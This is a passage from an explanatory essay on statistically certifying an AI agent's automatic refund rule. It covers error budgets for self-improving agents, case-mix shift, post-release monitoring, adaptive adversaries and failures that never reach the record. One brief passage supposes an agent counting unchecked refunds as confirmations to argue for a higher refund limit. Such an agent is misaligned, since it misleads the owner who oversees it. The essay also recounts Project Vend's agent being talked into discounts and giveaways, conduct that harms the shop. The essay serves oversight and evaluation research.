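The researchers also calculated how often their betting test would accept a real but small improvement when each test can use at most 512 observations. It accepts the improvement 28.7% of the time at the full 5% level, 4.6% as the tenth test in the budget, and 1.0% as the fortieth. No valid test with 512 observations could exceed about 15% at the tenth attempt or 4% at the fortieth, which limits how much a better test could help.

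They prove that if there is a fixed limit on the evidence any one test can provide, a system with such a budget will accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever and good proposals keep coming. They credit Jean Feng and colleagues with describing a similar decline in 2021, for updates to medical prediction software. A shop owner who refused to check more than 400 refunds per rule could certify only the first rule the agent proposed, because the second needs 477. If the owner will check more cases for later rules, the decline is much gentler, because the hundredth rule needs only about three times as many clean trials as the first.

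In a small demonstration with an image classifier, the system tested two changes, each on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The first change corrected 3,941 errors and introduced 954, so the system adopted it. The second had seemed like a slight improvement during development, but in the test it corrected 401 errors and introduced 405, so the system kept the old version. The demonstration shows that the procedure can run on a real model, but two tests are too few to measure how often it makes the wrong decision.

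Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, includes a similar budget in a larger design for a coding agent, which logs every decision and how much of the error budget it used. Sengupta states that each statistical part has a published proof, but that nobody has proved the combination safe and the test may keep rejecting every change indefinitely. To save time, Sengupta left the component that applies this test to the agent's changes to its own prompts and step limits out of the live experiments, so the improvements reported on software tasks are no evidence of how the test performs.

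### Limiting the share of bad rules

An owner who can tolerate a few bad rules may prefer to limit the proportion of certified rules that are bad. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) does this for agents that revise their own prompts, memory and workflows. Its method, TRUST, limits the expected proportion of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss.

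TRUST also has a budget, but a test uses less of it when the agent has already accepted many changes. After r accepted changes, a test at error level α uses α/(r + 1). A bad change accepted now will be one of at least r + 1 accepted changes, so it can add at most 1/(r + 1) to the share of accepted changes that are bad. The test accepts a bad change with probability at most α, so on average it adds at most α/(r + 1) to that share. If these amounts add up to no more than the budget, the expected bad share can't exceed the budget either.

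If a budget of 30% is spread evenly over 30 rounds, each round may use one percentage point, so the first test has an error level of 1%. After four acceptances, the same percentage point allows a test at 5%, so the required evidence becomes weaker as more changes are accepted. A language model may assign more of the budget to proposals that look promising. Its mistakes can waste the budget but can't invalidate the guarantee, because it decides before the test begins.

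Gao and colleagues compared five ways of accepting changes on three benchmarks (two of questions about texts and one of programming problems) with two language models. They ran each of the six combinations of benchmark and model five times, with 30 rounds per run. The table averages the results of these runs. It counts an accepted change as bad if it brought no improvement, which is a stricter standard than the guarantee uses.

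| Method | Gain in score (percentage points) | Bad share of accepted changes | Share of helpful changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep whatever scores higher | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| Betting test for each change (ZayxShawn) | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Whole-history budget with Hoeffding's inequality | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Whole-history budget with a Bernstein bound | 0 | 0% | 0% |

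The two methods with a whole-history budget accepted only three changes in total across all the runs. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that such guarantees are too conservative in practice, but much of the conservatism must come from the choice of inequality. If a 5% budget is split evenly over 30 rounds, Hoeffding's inequality requires an observed gain of 25 percentage points even with all 200 available validation examples. Wu and colleagues' own simulations used betting tests, which need far less evidence when the results are consistent.

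TRUST's advantage over the per-change betting test is small, and its guarantee is weak at these settings. The guarantee allows a bad share of up to 30% and counts a change as bad only if it lowers the true score by at least ten points. It also depends on an assumption about how much reusing the validation examples inflates the scores of later candidates. TRUST subtracts a correction for this inflation, but Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right size of the correction from data. In one of the six combinations, the bad share was 23% without the correction, 10% with the correction they used, and zero with one three times as large.

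If every rule an agent proposes is bad, limiting the share of bad rules among those certified is as strict as limiting the chance that any bad rule ever passes, because a single certificate makes the bad share 100%. When most rules are good, limiting the share is less strict. With a 5% limit, an agent that has 100 certified rules may have about five bad ones, and it could get there by proposing 95 trivial rules about greetings and opening hours. The share also counts rules instead of uses, so a bad rule that pays out refunds every day counts the same as a good one that applies once a year. For rules that can spend the shop's money, the owner would do better to keep a separate error budget and limit the chance that any bad one ever passes.

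## When later cases differ from the tested ones

The owner tests the refund rule on this month's requests and then relies on it for next month's. Even a flawless set of trials supports that step only if the later requests resemble the earlier ones. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that for this reason it makes little sense to speak of the reliability of a language model without saying who uses it and how. The same holds for the refund rule, whose failure rate depends on the requests it receives. If the rule's output depends only on the case, that rate is

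p = Σ (share of case x in use) × (1 if the rule is wrong on x, 0 if it is right)

Reliability engineers call the set of shares the operational profile, or the *case mix*. To show how much it matters, Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. But if people start using the software differently, a fault that used to cause a failure once in 5,000 years can start causing one every five years.

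Either part of the formula can change while the rule's wording stays the same. The shares change if gift orders, which are rare in October, make up a third of requests in December. The right answers change if the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, because some requests that used to deserve a refund no longer do. Relying on the rule can also change who asks for refunds, once customers learn that those under $50 are automatic. These changes need different remedies, and the arithmetic is most complete for a change in the mix of cases.

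### A new case mix

Bishop and Povyakalo worked out how to bound the failure rate after a clean run when the mix of cases in use differs from the mix in testing. Suppose the cases fall into separate classes. Class i had nᵢ tests, makes up a share sᵢ of cases in use, and has an unknown failure rate qᵢ. The probability of a clean run is the product of (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ over all the classes. As with a single class, a combination of failure rates counts as consistent with the clean run if it makes this probability at least α. The bound is the highest overall failure rate, Σ sᵢqᵢ, among those combinations.

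Because (1 − q)ⁿ is never larger than e^(−qn), every combination left open must satisfy

Σ qᵢnᵢ ≤ ln(1/α)

At an error level of 0.05 the right-hand side is about 3. We can treat that 3 as an allowance to distribute among the classes. Raising the failure rate of class i uses up the allowance in proportion to nᵢ and raises the overall failure rate in proportion to sᵢ. The worst case therefore spends everything on the class with the largest sᵢ/nᵢ. If N is the total number of tests and tᵢ = nᵢ/N is the share of class i in testing, the bound is

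largest value of (sᵢ/tᵢ) × ln(1/α)/N

The second factor is 3/N. A new mix of classes multiplies it by the largest ratio of a class's share in use to its share in testing.

Their example has 3,000 clean tests in five classes. The third class then becomes much more common in use, and the fifth correspondingly less common.

| Class | Clean tests | Share in testing | New share in use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
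| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.8 |

With the original mix, the 95% bound is about 0.001. Multiplying by 51 gives 0.051, which is somewhat too cautious because the exponential approximation is poor for a class with so few tests. Six clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39% in the third class, and 39% of 10.2% gives the exact bound, 0.040.

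Most of the 3,000 tests are now irrelevant. An engineer assembling a sample with the new mix from the old tests could keep all six from the third class but only 53 of the others, since six is 10.2% of 59. Bishop and Povyakalo also warn that Ehrenberger's older formula, which adds contributions from all the classes, gives far too low a bound in this example.

Adding 300 tests of the third class brings its total to 306, and if they are all clean, the bound for the new mix returns to 0.001 with only 10% more testing. But the engineers may not know which class will grow. The first class had only 234 tests, and if its share rose by ten percentage points instead, the bound would be about 0.0023. (The paper's table gives 0.0022, but its text describes a 2.3-fold increase, which fits 0.0023.) With 300 extra tests for every class, or 1,500 in all, the bound stays at 0.001 as long as no class's share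 grows by more than ten points.

For a class with no tests, the ratio is infinite. But the failure rate in that class can't exceed 100%, so the class adds at most its whole share in use to the bound. If the owner tested no gift orders and 5% of next month's requests are gifts, 299 clean trials give a bound of about 6% instead of 1%. A million more clean trials of ordinary orders would not bring the bound below 5%.

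Suppose instead that 30 of 300 clean trials were gift orders, and that gifts increase from 10% of requests to 30% in December. The largest ratio is then 3, and the exact bound rises from 1.0% to 2.9%. Another 60 clean gift orders would bring it back to 1.0%. The owner has good reason to worry about gift orders in particular, because someone returning a gift may give the buyer's order number.

### A good average with a failing group

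The case mix can stay exactly the same and still conceal a serious fault. Lanotte calls this a *masked core failure*. The designer of a monitoring system marks some situations as protected because failure there is dangerous, such as the hospital alarms that a clinical protocol says staff must escalate. If protected cases make up a share w of the total, then

overall success rate = w × (success rate on protected cases) + (1 − w) × (success rate on the rest)

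If w is 5%, an overall success rate of 95% could mean that the system succeeds on 99% of protected cases and about 94.8% of the others, or that it fails on every protected case and succeeds on all the others. Lanotte proves that a test of the average alone will eventually certify the second kind of system if its overall rate is above the threshold, and that a test which also requires a separate bound for protected cases will never certify it.

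The separate bound can take decades to reach. For a required success rate of 90% on protected cases, Lanotte's method needs 928 such cases without a failure. If protected cases are 1% of the total, collecting 928 of them takes 92,800 cases on average, or almost 39 years at the shop's 200 requests a month.

The figure of 928 is high largely because it comes from a loose inequality and a schedule for repeated looks that requires many extra cases. At the same error level of 1.25%, a half-stake bet would need 82 protected cases, and an exact test with one planned look would need 42. With any of these methods, an owner who waits for protected cases to turn up must still divide the number needed by the protected share to get the total number of cases, so even 42 would take 21 months. The owner could instead look for protected cases among old requests or write realistic ones, provided they are as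 hard for the agent as the real ones. Until there are enough, the agent can send protected cases to the owner and handle only the rest.

### The same request with a different right answer

Husain's *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster* reports that a café accused a customer of claiming a refund with an AI-generated photo. A photo used to be fairly good evidence that a delivery was ruined, but the same message with the same kind of photo may now deserve a refusal. Mondaq's *The rise of AI generated damage claims* adds that automated systems often pay before anyone inspects the goods, so a mistaken refund may never be discovered.

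Adjusting for the case mix can't fix this, because the old trials record the wrong answer for today's cases. Sometimes the owner can re-mark the old trials. If the shop shortens its return period and the records include purchase dates, the owner can go through the 300 old trials and count the refunds between day 15 and day 30 as failures. If there are 12, the rule fails on 4% of the old sample, and the owner learns this without checking any new requests. Re-marking doesn't work for fake photos, because the old records don't show how the agent handles them.

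Whether a change counts as a new mix or a new answer depends partly on how the owner describes the cases. If the record noted whether each photo was genuine, fake photos would be a class with no tests. But the owner can't tell from the message alone whether a photo is genuine, so two requests that look identical can have different right answers.

### Customers who learn the rule

While the owner checks every refund, a dishonest customer has little to gain from a false claim. Releasing the rule removes that deterrent, so customers will have different incentives than they did during the trials.

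Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop run by an AI agent called Claudius. Customers persuaded it over Slack to give them many discount codes, and it let many other people use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. A count of correct sales made before the first discount code would not have predicted any of this.

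Large retailers seem to be careful about what customers can learn about their refund rules. According to ABC News' *Many retailers offer 'returnless refunds'*, companies that refund cheap goods without asking for them back do so somewhat sporadically and say little about it. Total Retail's *Why keep it returns should be illegal* argues that customers who work out which products or prices trigger automatic refunds create a fraud risk. It is an opinion piece and doesn't measure the effect, but it quotes a National Retail Federation figure that 9% of returns are fraudulent, far above the owner's tolerance.

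A small increase in the cases a rule gets wrong can invalidate its certificate. Suppose one request in 200 is a false claim when the rule goes live, and the number of false claims grows by half each month. The failure rate is 1.1% in the third month and about 30% in the twelfth.

Researchers call this *performative prediction*, meaning that acting on a prediction changes the thing being predicted. Sengupta cites a result by Perdomo and colleagues that a system which keeps retraining on data it has influenced will stabilize, under certain conditions, if the data respond weakly enough to each change. Sengupta also points out that a theorem's conclusion can still be true when its assumptions are violated, though the theorem no longer guarantees it. The refund rule may well stay below 1% after release, but the trials no longer prove that it will.

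The owner can learn more by testing the rule the way it will be used, with the agent paying each refund at once and the owner checking it afterwards. Customers see the same automatic approval they would see after a full release, so the test shows some of how they react to it. The shop loses any wrong refunds it can't recover, and the test works only if it lasts long enough for word to spread.

### What each test assumes about the future

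The exact binomial bound describes the failure rate in the population the trials came from, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the average rate over the trials themselves. Neither guarantees that the rate will stay the same once refunds are unsupervised.

Bayesian methods can give the chance that next month's 200 refunds will all be correct, but they assume that next month's failure rate is the same unknown number as this month's. To allow for a change, the owner needs a joint prior, which describes how plausible each pair of old and new rates is. The joint priors that Zhao and colleagues used for a car with updated software also work for the same car in a new environment.

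Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the idea to a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and now faces the summer. Their assessor is 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 driving scenarios, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The second belief draws on evidence such as weather and traffic records, with the share of difficult scenarios falling from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. They want to show that the summer failure rate is at most one in a thousand. They report that after 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 failure-free winter ones raises the worst-case confidence in this claim from 84.4% to 89.9%. By their estimate, 1,000 winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones.

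Even the 89.9% is too high for a worst case. Consider this prior:

| Probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0% | Just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 |

It is consistent with everything the assessor believes, and the same record gives it a confidence of only 84.7%. The shop's owner is in an even weaker position, because the method needs good reasons to think that the new period is no worse than the old one. The owner has reasons to think it will be worse, since more gift orders are coming in December.

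An anytime-valid test lets the owner keep adding checked refunds after release without starting a new test, but its guarantee does not cover refunds that nobody checks. Lanotte notes that the first case a newly activated version handles is not the next case in the certified series. Some confidence sequences even become misleading after a change, because they permanently rule out high failure rates after early successes and so can't show that the rate has since risen.

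### Reweighting the old trials

If only the case mix has changed, the owner can correct for it with *importance weighting*, which multiplies each old trial's result by its class's share in use divided by that class's share in testing. If gifts go from 10% of cases to 30%, a wrong gift refund counts as three failures, and one on an ordinary order counts as 0.78 (70/90). The weighted average of the failures is then an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in December.

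The main condition is that the right answer for a given case must have the same distribution before and after the change, according to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which examines language models that grade other models' answers. The trials must also have included every kind of future case, because no weighting can make up for a kind that was never tested.

Weighted results also need different bounds. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) explains that the binomial formulas don't apply because a weighted failure is no longer 0 or 1, and that the replacement bound depends on the largest weight. With Hoeffding's inequality and a largest weight of 3, a tolerance of 1% would require about 135,000 clean trials, nine times the unweighted number. Bishop and Povyakalo's method needs only about 900, because their multiplier is the largest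 importance weight and a clean run lets them apply it directly to the exact bound. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that cutting off large weights generally biases the estimate.

Zhao notes that testers can also sample failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then weight the results to correct for this. If gift orders make up half the trials but only 30% of requests, each gift trial gets a weight of 0.6, and the owner learns more about the class that worries them most.

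All this assumes that the owner knows the shares, but the owner would have to estimate them, perhaps by counting gift orders among the first 200 requests in December. If 60 are gift orders, the true share could plausibly be as high as 37%. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for that share and 2.5% for the failure rate raises the bound from 2.9% to about 4.3%. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) finds that treating even an unbiased estimate of the weights as exact leaves a systematic gap between the intended 90% coverage and the actual coverage.

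Having to estimate complicated weights can sharply reduce how often a rule can be certified. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that has to answer at least a set share of incoming questions and keep its error rate below a limit after the mix of questions has changed. In 1,024 simulated settings, the paper's method issued a certificate in 583 when the weights were known, but in only eight when they were estimated. Neither version issued a false certificate, whereas a simple plug-in method without a guarantee showed significant violations in 662 settings. When the questions changed from ones about one collection of texts to ones about news articles, the paper's method refused to certify. For a rule that can spend money, refusing is much better than relying on a guess about the weights.

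### A certificate for each kind of case

An owner who can't predict the mix of classes can instead test each class separately. The overall failure rate is a weighted average of the class rates, so if every class is within the tolerance, every mix of them is too.

At a tolerance of 1%, this takes 299 clean trials per class, or 1,495 for five classes. If the owner releases the rule only when all five have passed, the error level needs no correction for multiple tests. If a class is bad, a false certificate would require that class to pass its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the owner instead releases each class as it passes, a correction is needed to keep the total chance of a mistake at 5%.

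The owner can run fewer trials if no class will ever exceed a known share of requests. If the owner is sure that this limit is 40%, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives 0.4 × ln(20)/0.01, or 120 clean trials per class and 600 in all. That is twice the number for a known and stable mix, but the extra testing is reasonable because the owner doesn't have to predict the later mix exactly.

The owner has to fix the classes in advance, and every future request has to belong to one of them. A short program can enforce this by sending anything unfamiliar to the owner. The failure rate within each class must also stay the same, which is harder to ensure. Zhao points out that rewording a task can change how a language model behaves. A class called "late delivery" may therefore contain easy and hard versions, and its failure rate can change if their proportions shift.

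### Expiry dates

An expiry date on a certificate limits how long an unnoticed change can do damage. Rushby and colleagues describe a similar six-month horizon for new aircraft. Renewing the certificate requires new evidence from current cases.

Certifying the rule at 1% takes a small shop about six weeks of checking every refund. If the certificate then lasts three months before it must be renewed, the owner spends a third of the year checking. At a tolerance of 5%, certification takes only 59 clean trials, or nine days, which makes quarterly renewal much more practical.

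An expiry date also works only if changes are slow compared with the period it allows. The shop could pay for fake photos for most of three months before the next test. Zhao therefore recommends reassessing whenever the service, its use or how it is measured changes. The refund rule already needs a new count when the language model changes. The certificate should also lapse when the return policy changes or a holiday sale begins, even before its expiry date.

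### Monitoring after release

The owner can also keep checking some refunds and withdraw the rule if it gets worse. Checking the results repeatedly causes the same problem here as it does before certification. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested what it calls standard industry practice, which compares the most recent results with a baseline at the 5% level after every observation. On two datasets in which nothing had changed, this method raised a false alarm in 75% and 67% of runs. In runs with a real change, some of its alarms came before the change. An anytime-valid monitor kept false alarms within its limit. The study also considers whether the system or the judge has changed. This matters for the shop too, because the failure rate will fall if the owner gets tired and approves more freely.

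A betting test can do this job if the owner bets that the failure rate is above 1%. A bet suited to a rate of 5% multiplies the money by 5 after each failure and by 0.96 after each success. The owner starts with $1 and withdraws the rule if the money reaches $20. If the failure rate never exceeds 1%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. If the rate is 5% from the day of release, the alarm comes after roughly 90 refunds on average, including four or five wrong ones.

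Smaller changes take far longer to detect. At a failure rate of 2%, the same bet tends to lose money and may never trigger the alarm. A bet suited to 2% needs more than 800 refunds on average, which takes over four months if the owner checks every one. If the owner checks only one refund in ten, chosen at random, all these delays become ten times as long. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a monitor that tracks how well a model's stated probabilities match the outcomes. The monitor detected a gradually expanding change in 96.2% of runs, but only after 1,919 observations on average, which is more than nine months of requests at the shop.

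A long run of successes can also delay the alarm. After 200 correct refunds, the bet suited to 5% has shrunk from $1 to less than a tenth of a cent, and it takes several extra failures to make up the loss. CUSUM, a classical method, avoids this by resetting the total to its starting value whenever it drops lower. But this makes a false alarm certain eventually, so its users choose an average time between false alarms instead of a limit on the probability of ever having one.

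The owner also has to decide what to watch. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) monitors how often a question-answering system misses the right answer. In tests that changed the system's internal scores without causing more misses, this monitor raised an alarm in 0.3% of runs, while a monitor that reacted to the scores raised one in 96.9%. Watching failures avoids these needless alarms, but the owner has to wait for failures to happen and be discovered. The share of gift orders is visible immediately, so a sensible owner would treat a jump in that share as a reason to check more refunds, and use the failures to decide whether to withdraw the rule.

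### Opponents who adapt

Gradual changes leave some trace in the cases an owner continues to check, but a deliberate opponent can wait until the checking stops. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no test before certification can rule this out. If the opponent's behaviour during the test is indistinguishable from ordinary use, the results are the same whether or not the opponent exists. A stricter error level or a longer test doesn't help, because a method that certifies good systems will also certify a system facing such an opponent. The expected harm then grows in proportion to the number of unchecked cases.

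The statistical guarantee is still correct, since the failure rate during the trials was low. Singh's result requires that the opponent can tell when certification has happened, that the certificate is permanent, and that nobody checks afterwards. Singh shows that continued monitoring, with the power to withdraw the certificate, can limit the growth of excess harm to roughly the square root of the number of cases, rather than letting it grow in direct proportion. In experiments, monitoring reduced the harm without eliminating it, and the system completed fewer tasks because some withdrawals came before the work was finished.

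The shop can keep making random checks that customers can't predict, so that there is never a safe time to start cheating. It can also cap automatic refunds at, say, two per customer and $500 a week in total. The weekly cap limits the loss to $500 a week even if every premise behind the certificate is wrong.

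## When failures do not reach the record

Random checks after release protect the shop only if the checker recognises a wrong refund, and the trials before release have the same limitation. Every test described so far counts a case as a success unless someone has recorded a failure, so an unnoticed mistake improves the rule's record. Feedback is *selective* when the chance of seeing an outcome depends on what the system or its reviewer did, or on the outcome itself.

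### How failures go missing

Some outcomes become visible only if someone acts. A doctor sees how a patient does on the chosen treatment, but never how the patient would have done on the alternative. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Individualized Treatment Selection under Partial Feedback* that a system that keeps following its current predictions may therefore learn too little about the option it rarely picks. In the shop, when the owner refuses a refund, the customer leaves and the owner may never find out whether the claim was honest. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with a car's safety monitor. If the monitor brakes and there is no crash, the braking may still have been unnecessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise.

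When the owner knows which outcomes are missing, the worst case is easy to work out. Suppose 300 requests met the rule's conditions, and the owner could establish the right answer for 240 of them, all of which the rule got right. The rule may have got all of the other 60 wrong, so its failure rate in this sample could be anything from 0% to 20%. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates such ranges for the average loss in the worst cases, and ranks the missing outcomes by how much learning each one would narrow the range relative to the cost of learning it.

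A reviewer can also stop failures before they reach the record. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* warns of this in the section that derives its promotion thresholds. Its ledger counts actions that a human approved, and promotion then removes the human. If the reviewer was stopping the bad actions, a clean run is evidence about the reviewer, but the operator needs to know how the agent would perform alone. The paper offers no way to determine this from the ledger. Both of its writers work for Pheo, which sells the software that the paper evaluates, so they had no commercial reason to draw attention to this weakness.

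How serious the problem is depends on whether rejected proposals count as failures. If they do, a careful owner does no harm to the test, because a bad rule will rarely go 299 proposals without a rejection. But suppose the log holds only the refunds that the shop paid, and the owner catches every mistake. A rule that is wrong one time in five would then have 299 correct refunds in the log after about 374 proposals, yet after release one in five of its refunds would be wrong. Any rule that is sometimes right would eventually produce the same log, so the probability of a clean log is 1 whatever the failure rate. The likelihood ratio between any two rates is therefore also 1, and the log contains no evidence about the rule.

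Pheo's ledger holds more information than that, because a rejection resets its count to zero. If the reviewer catches every bad proposal, a long run without a rejection means a long run of good proposals, so Pheo's warning is a little too strong in that case. The warning applies in full if the reviewer quietly corrects a proposal and the log records an approval.

Treating the absence of a complaint as confirmation causes a different bias. If the shop wrongly refuses a refund, the customer will probably complain, but a customer who receives one by mistake has good reason to keep quiet. The shop will therefore learn about nearly all wrong refusals but almost no wrong refunds, which are the only mistakes the refund rule can make.

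Other failures reach the record late. A stock count may show, months after a refund, that the goods never came back, but until then nothing in the record distinguishes that refund from a correct one.

### Dividing by the chance of noticing

Suppose the owner notices each failure with probability d, whatever happens in other cases. A trial then enters the record as a failure with probability dp, and a clean record of n trials has probability (1 − dp)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α and solving for p gives

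p = (1 − α^(1/n)) / d

If the owner notices only a fraction d of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is the exact bound divided by d. After 59 clean trials, the bound is 5% if the owner notices every failure and 9.9% if the owner notices half of them.

| Chance of noticing a failure | Bound after 59 clean trials | Bound after 299 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
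| 100% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 80% | 6.2% | 1.2% | 373 |
| 50% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 598 |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 100% | 99.7% | 29,956 |

Vets make this correction routinely. To show that a herd is free of a disease, they test a sample of its animals, but the test misses some infections. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists sample-size formulas that all allow for these misses. *Use of a voluntary testing program to study the spatial epidemiology* applies one of them to Johne's disease, an intestinal infection, in Minnesota dairy herds. The milk test detects 52% of infected cows, and the researchers assumed that 10% of cows in an infected herd have the disease. In a very large herd, 95% confidence would then require 57 negative cows, compared with 29 if the test were perfect. If a herd had no positive cows but too few had been tested, the researchers left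 it out of the analysis instead of calling it healthy.

The owner needs a value for d to use the formula. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft scheme for describing how reliable a bank's agents are, suggests a way to measure it. Someone occasionally plants a materially wrong proposal, checks whether the reviewer catches it, and intercepts it before it takes effect. The scheme also uses how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. If reviewers approve by reflex, the scheme classifies the agent by how it operates in practice, even if the software requires approval for every step.

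Suppose the owner catches 40 of 50 planted refunds. The estimate of d is then 80%, but d could plausibly be as low as 66%. If the owner allows a 2.5% chance of error for each of d and the failure rate, 299 clean trials put an upper bound of 1.9% on the failure rate, and certifying the rule at 1% takes 555 clean trials. This works only if the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones, since an owner who catches every wrong order number may still miss a good fake photo.

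If d is completely unknown, the data give no useful bound. A rule that always fails, judged by someone who almost never notices, can be as likely to produce a clean record as a good rule judged by an expert. Adding trials doesn't help, because for any number of trials, a small enough d makes a clean record likely.

Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1994) studied this problem in software testing in *The effect of imperfect error detection on reliability assessment via life testing*. They observe that typical analyses assume testers see every failure. They find that imperfect detection need not prevent testers from bounding the failure rate at a very low value, but it limits how confident testers can be in that bound unless they make very strong assumptions about how failures are detected.

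Suppose there is a 2% chance that the refund rule's fault is one the owner would never recognise. A bad rule then has at least a 2% chance of a clean record, however long the test lasts. The owner can still reach a 5% error level with 347 clean trials instead of 299, but no number of trials will bring it down to 1%.

Late failures are easier to deal with, because d rises with time. Say each monthly stock count reveals half of the wrong refunds that earlier counts missed. After three months of 200 refunds each, the oldest refunds have been through three counts, so the shop would have noticed 87.5% of any failures among them. The figure is 75% for the second month and 50% for the newest. The 600 refunds count as about as much evidence as 425 fully checked ones (200 × 2.125), and the bound is 0.70% instead of 0.50%.

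An owner who doesn't know these percentages can set a waiting period long enough for nearly every failure to surface, and count each refund only after that period has passed. The period has to be the same for all refunds. If failures count as soon as they surface and all other refunds count as successes in the meantime, the newest part of the record will always show too few failures.

### The same mistake in every method

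Changing the statistical test does not correct for missing failures, because the record depends on the rule only through the product dp. Any estimate of p from the record is therefore an estimate of dp. Suppose a rule is wrong in 5% of cases and the owner notices one mistake in ten. The recorded failure rate is 0.5%, half the owner's tolerance of 1%. The exact test, which should almost never certify such a rule, passes it 22% of the time. A half-stake bet does worse because it continues until it certifies the rule, which it almost certainly will, after about 1,900 refunds on average.

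When failures are missing from the log, more data makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it. If the true failure rate is 5%, the log would show about 50 failures after 10,000 refunds. The exact bound and the credible bound from a uniform prior would then both be 0.63%, and even Hoeffding's inequality, the most cautious of the methods, would give only 1.7%.

A Bayesian can model the missing failures by choosing a prior for d as well as for p, but the conclusion then depends largely on that choice. Suppose the owner has 299 clean trials and starts with a uniform prior for the failure rate.

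| What the owner believes about d | 95% credible bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| It is 100% | 1.0% |
| Anything from 50% to 100% is equally likely | 1.5% |
| Anything from 0% to 100% is equally likely | 73% |

In the last row, a hundred times as many clean trials would lower the bound only to 58%. A clean record could mean that the rule is reliable or that the owner is inattentive, so information about d has to come from another source, such as planted errors.

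### After the owner stops checking

Before release, the owner looks up every order, and d may be close to 1. After release, the agent pays without asking, and nobody learns of a mistake unless a customer, a bank or a stock count reveals it. After a year the log may contain 2,400 refunds with no recorded failure, which would normally give a bound of 0.12%. If only one wrong refund in fifty is discovered, the bound is 6.2%. An agent that counts these refunds as confirmations could use them to argue for a higher refund limit.

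A system that decides when to ask an expert has the same problem. In *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020) trained programs to label words, for instance as names of people or organisations. Their system gets a rough guess for each uncertain word and asks an expert only if it predicts that the expert would disagree with the guess. If it wrongly predicts agreement, it doesn't ask, so it never gets the expert's label that would reveal the mistake.

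David Helmbold and colleagues analysed this kind of problem in 2000 under the name *apple tasting*. A learner has to decide whether to taste each apple or throw it away. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner can only find out whether an apple was good by tasting it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) describes the same problem in spam filters. People see the junk that reaches their inbox and can report it, but they rarely see the real messages sent to the spam folder.

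For the refund agent, tasting means asking the owner. An unnecessary question wastes the owner's time, while a wrong refund paid without a question goes unseen. Suppose the agent handles T requests, one kind of request is always wrong, and the agent doesn't know which. If it asks about a random share r of all requests, it will meet about 1/r of the wrong kind before it asks about one and discovers the fault. It will also ask about rT requests in total. The sum of the two,

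1/r + rT

is smallest when r = 1/√T, and it then equals 2√T. For a year's 2,400 requests, that means asking about 2% of them, with about 49 questions and up to 49 wrong refunds. If a wrong refund costs $50 and a question costs $1, the best rate is √(50/2,400), or 14%.

Helmbold and colleagues proved a general version, which Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate. Take a learner that always sees the right answer afterwards, and suppose it asks unnecessarily at most M₊ times and wrongly fails to ask at most M₋ times. A method that sees the answer only when it asks can then keep its average number of mistakes to at most

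M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

Random questions are what make this possible.

Raman and colleagues also show that when one of the candidate rules is always right, the lowest achievable number of mistakes stays constant, grows like √T or grows like T, depending on the set of candidates. The √T case doesn't occur when the learner always sees the answer. It does occur here when, for example, exactly one of infinitely many kinds of request is bad. If every kind but one is bad, the learner makes at most one mistake, because it asks every time and so sees every answer. A mostly good refund rule with a rare fault resembles the √T case.

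Later work has changed the assumptions, but the learner still needs to ask. Chase and Mehalel prove that a learner can manage without randomness if it makes somewhat more mistakes. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose which case to try next, as a company does when it picks applicants to interview. Some problems then become much easier, with mistakes growing no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. But by their criterion, the search for a single bad kind still leads to a number of mistakes that is about the square root of the number of cases.

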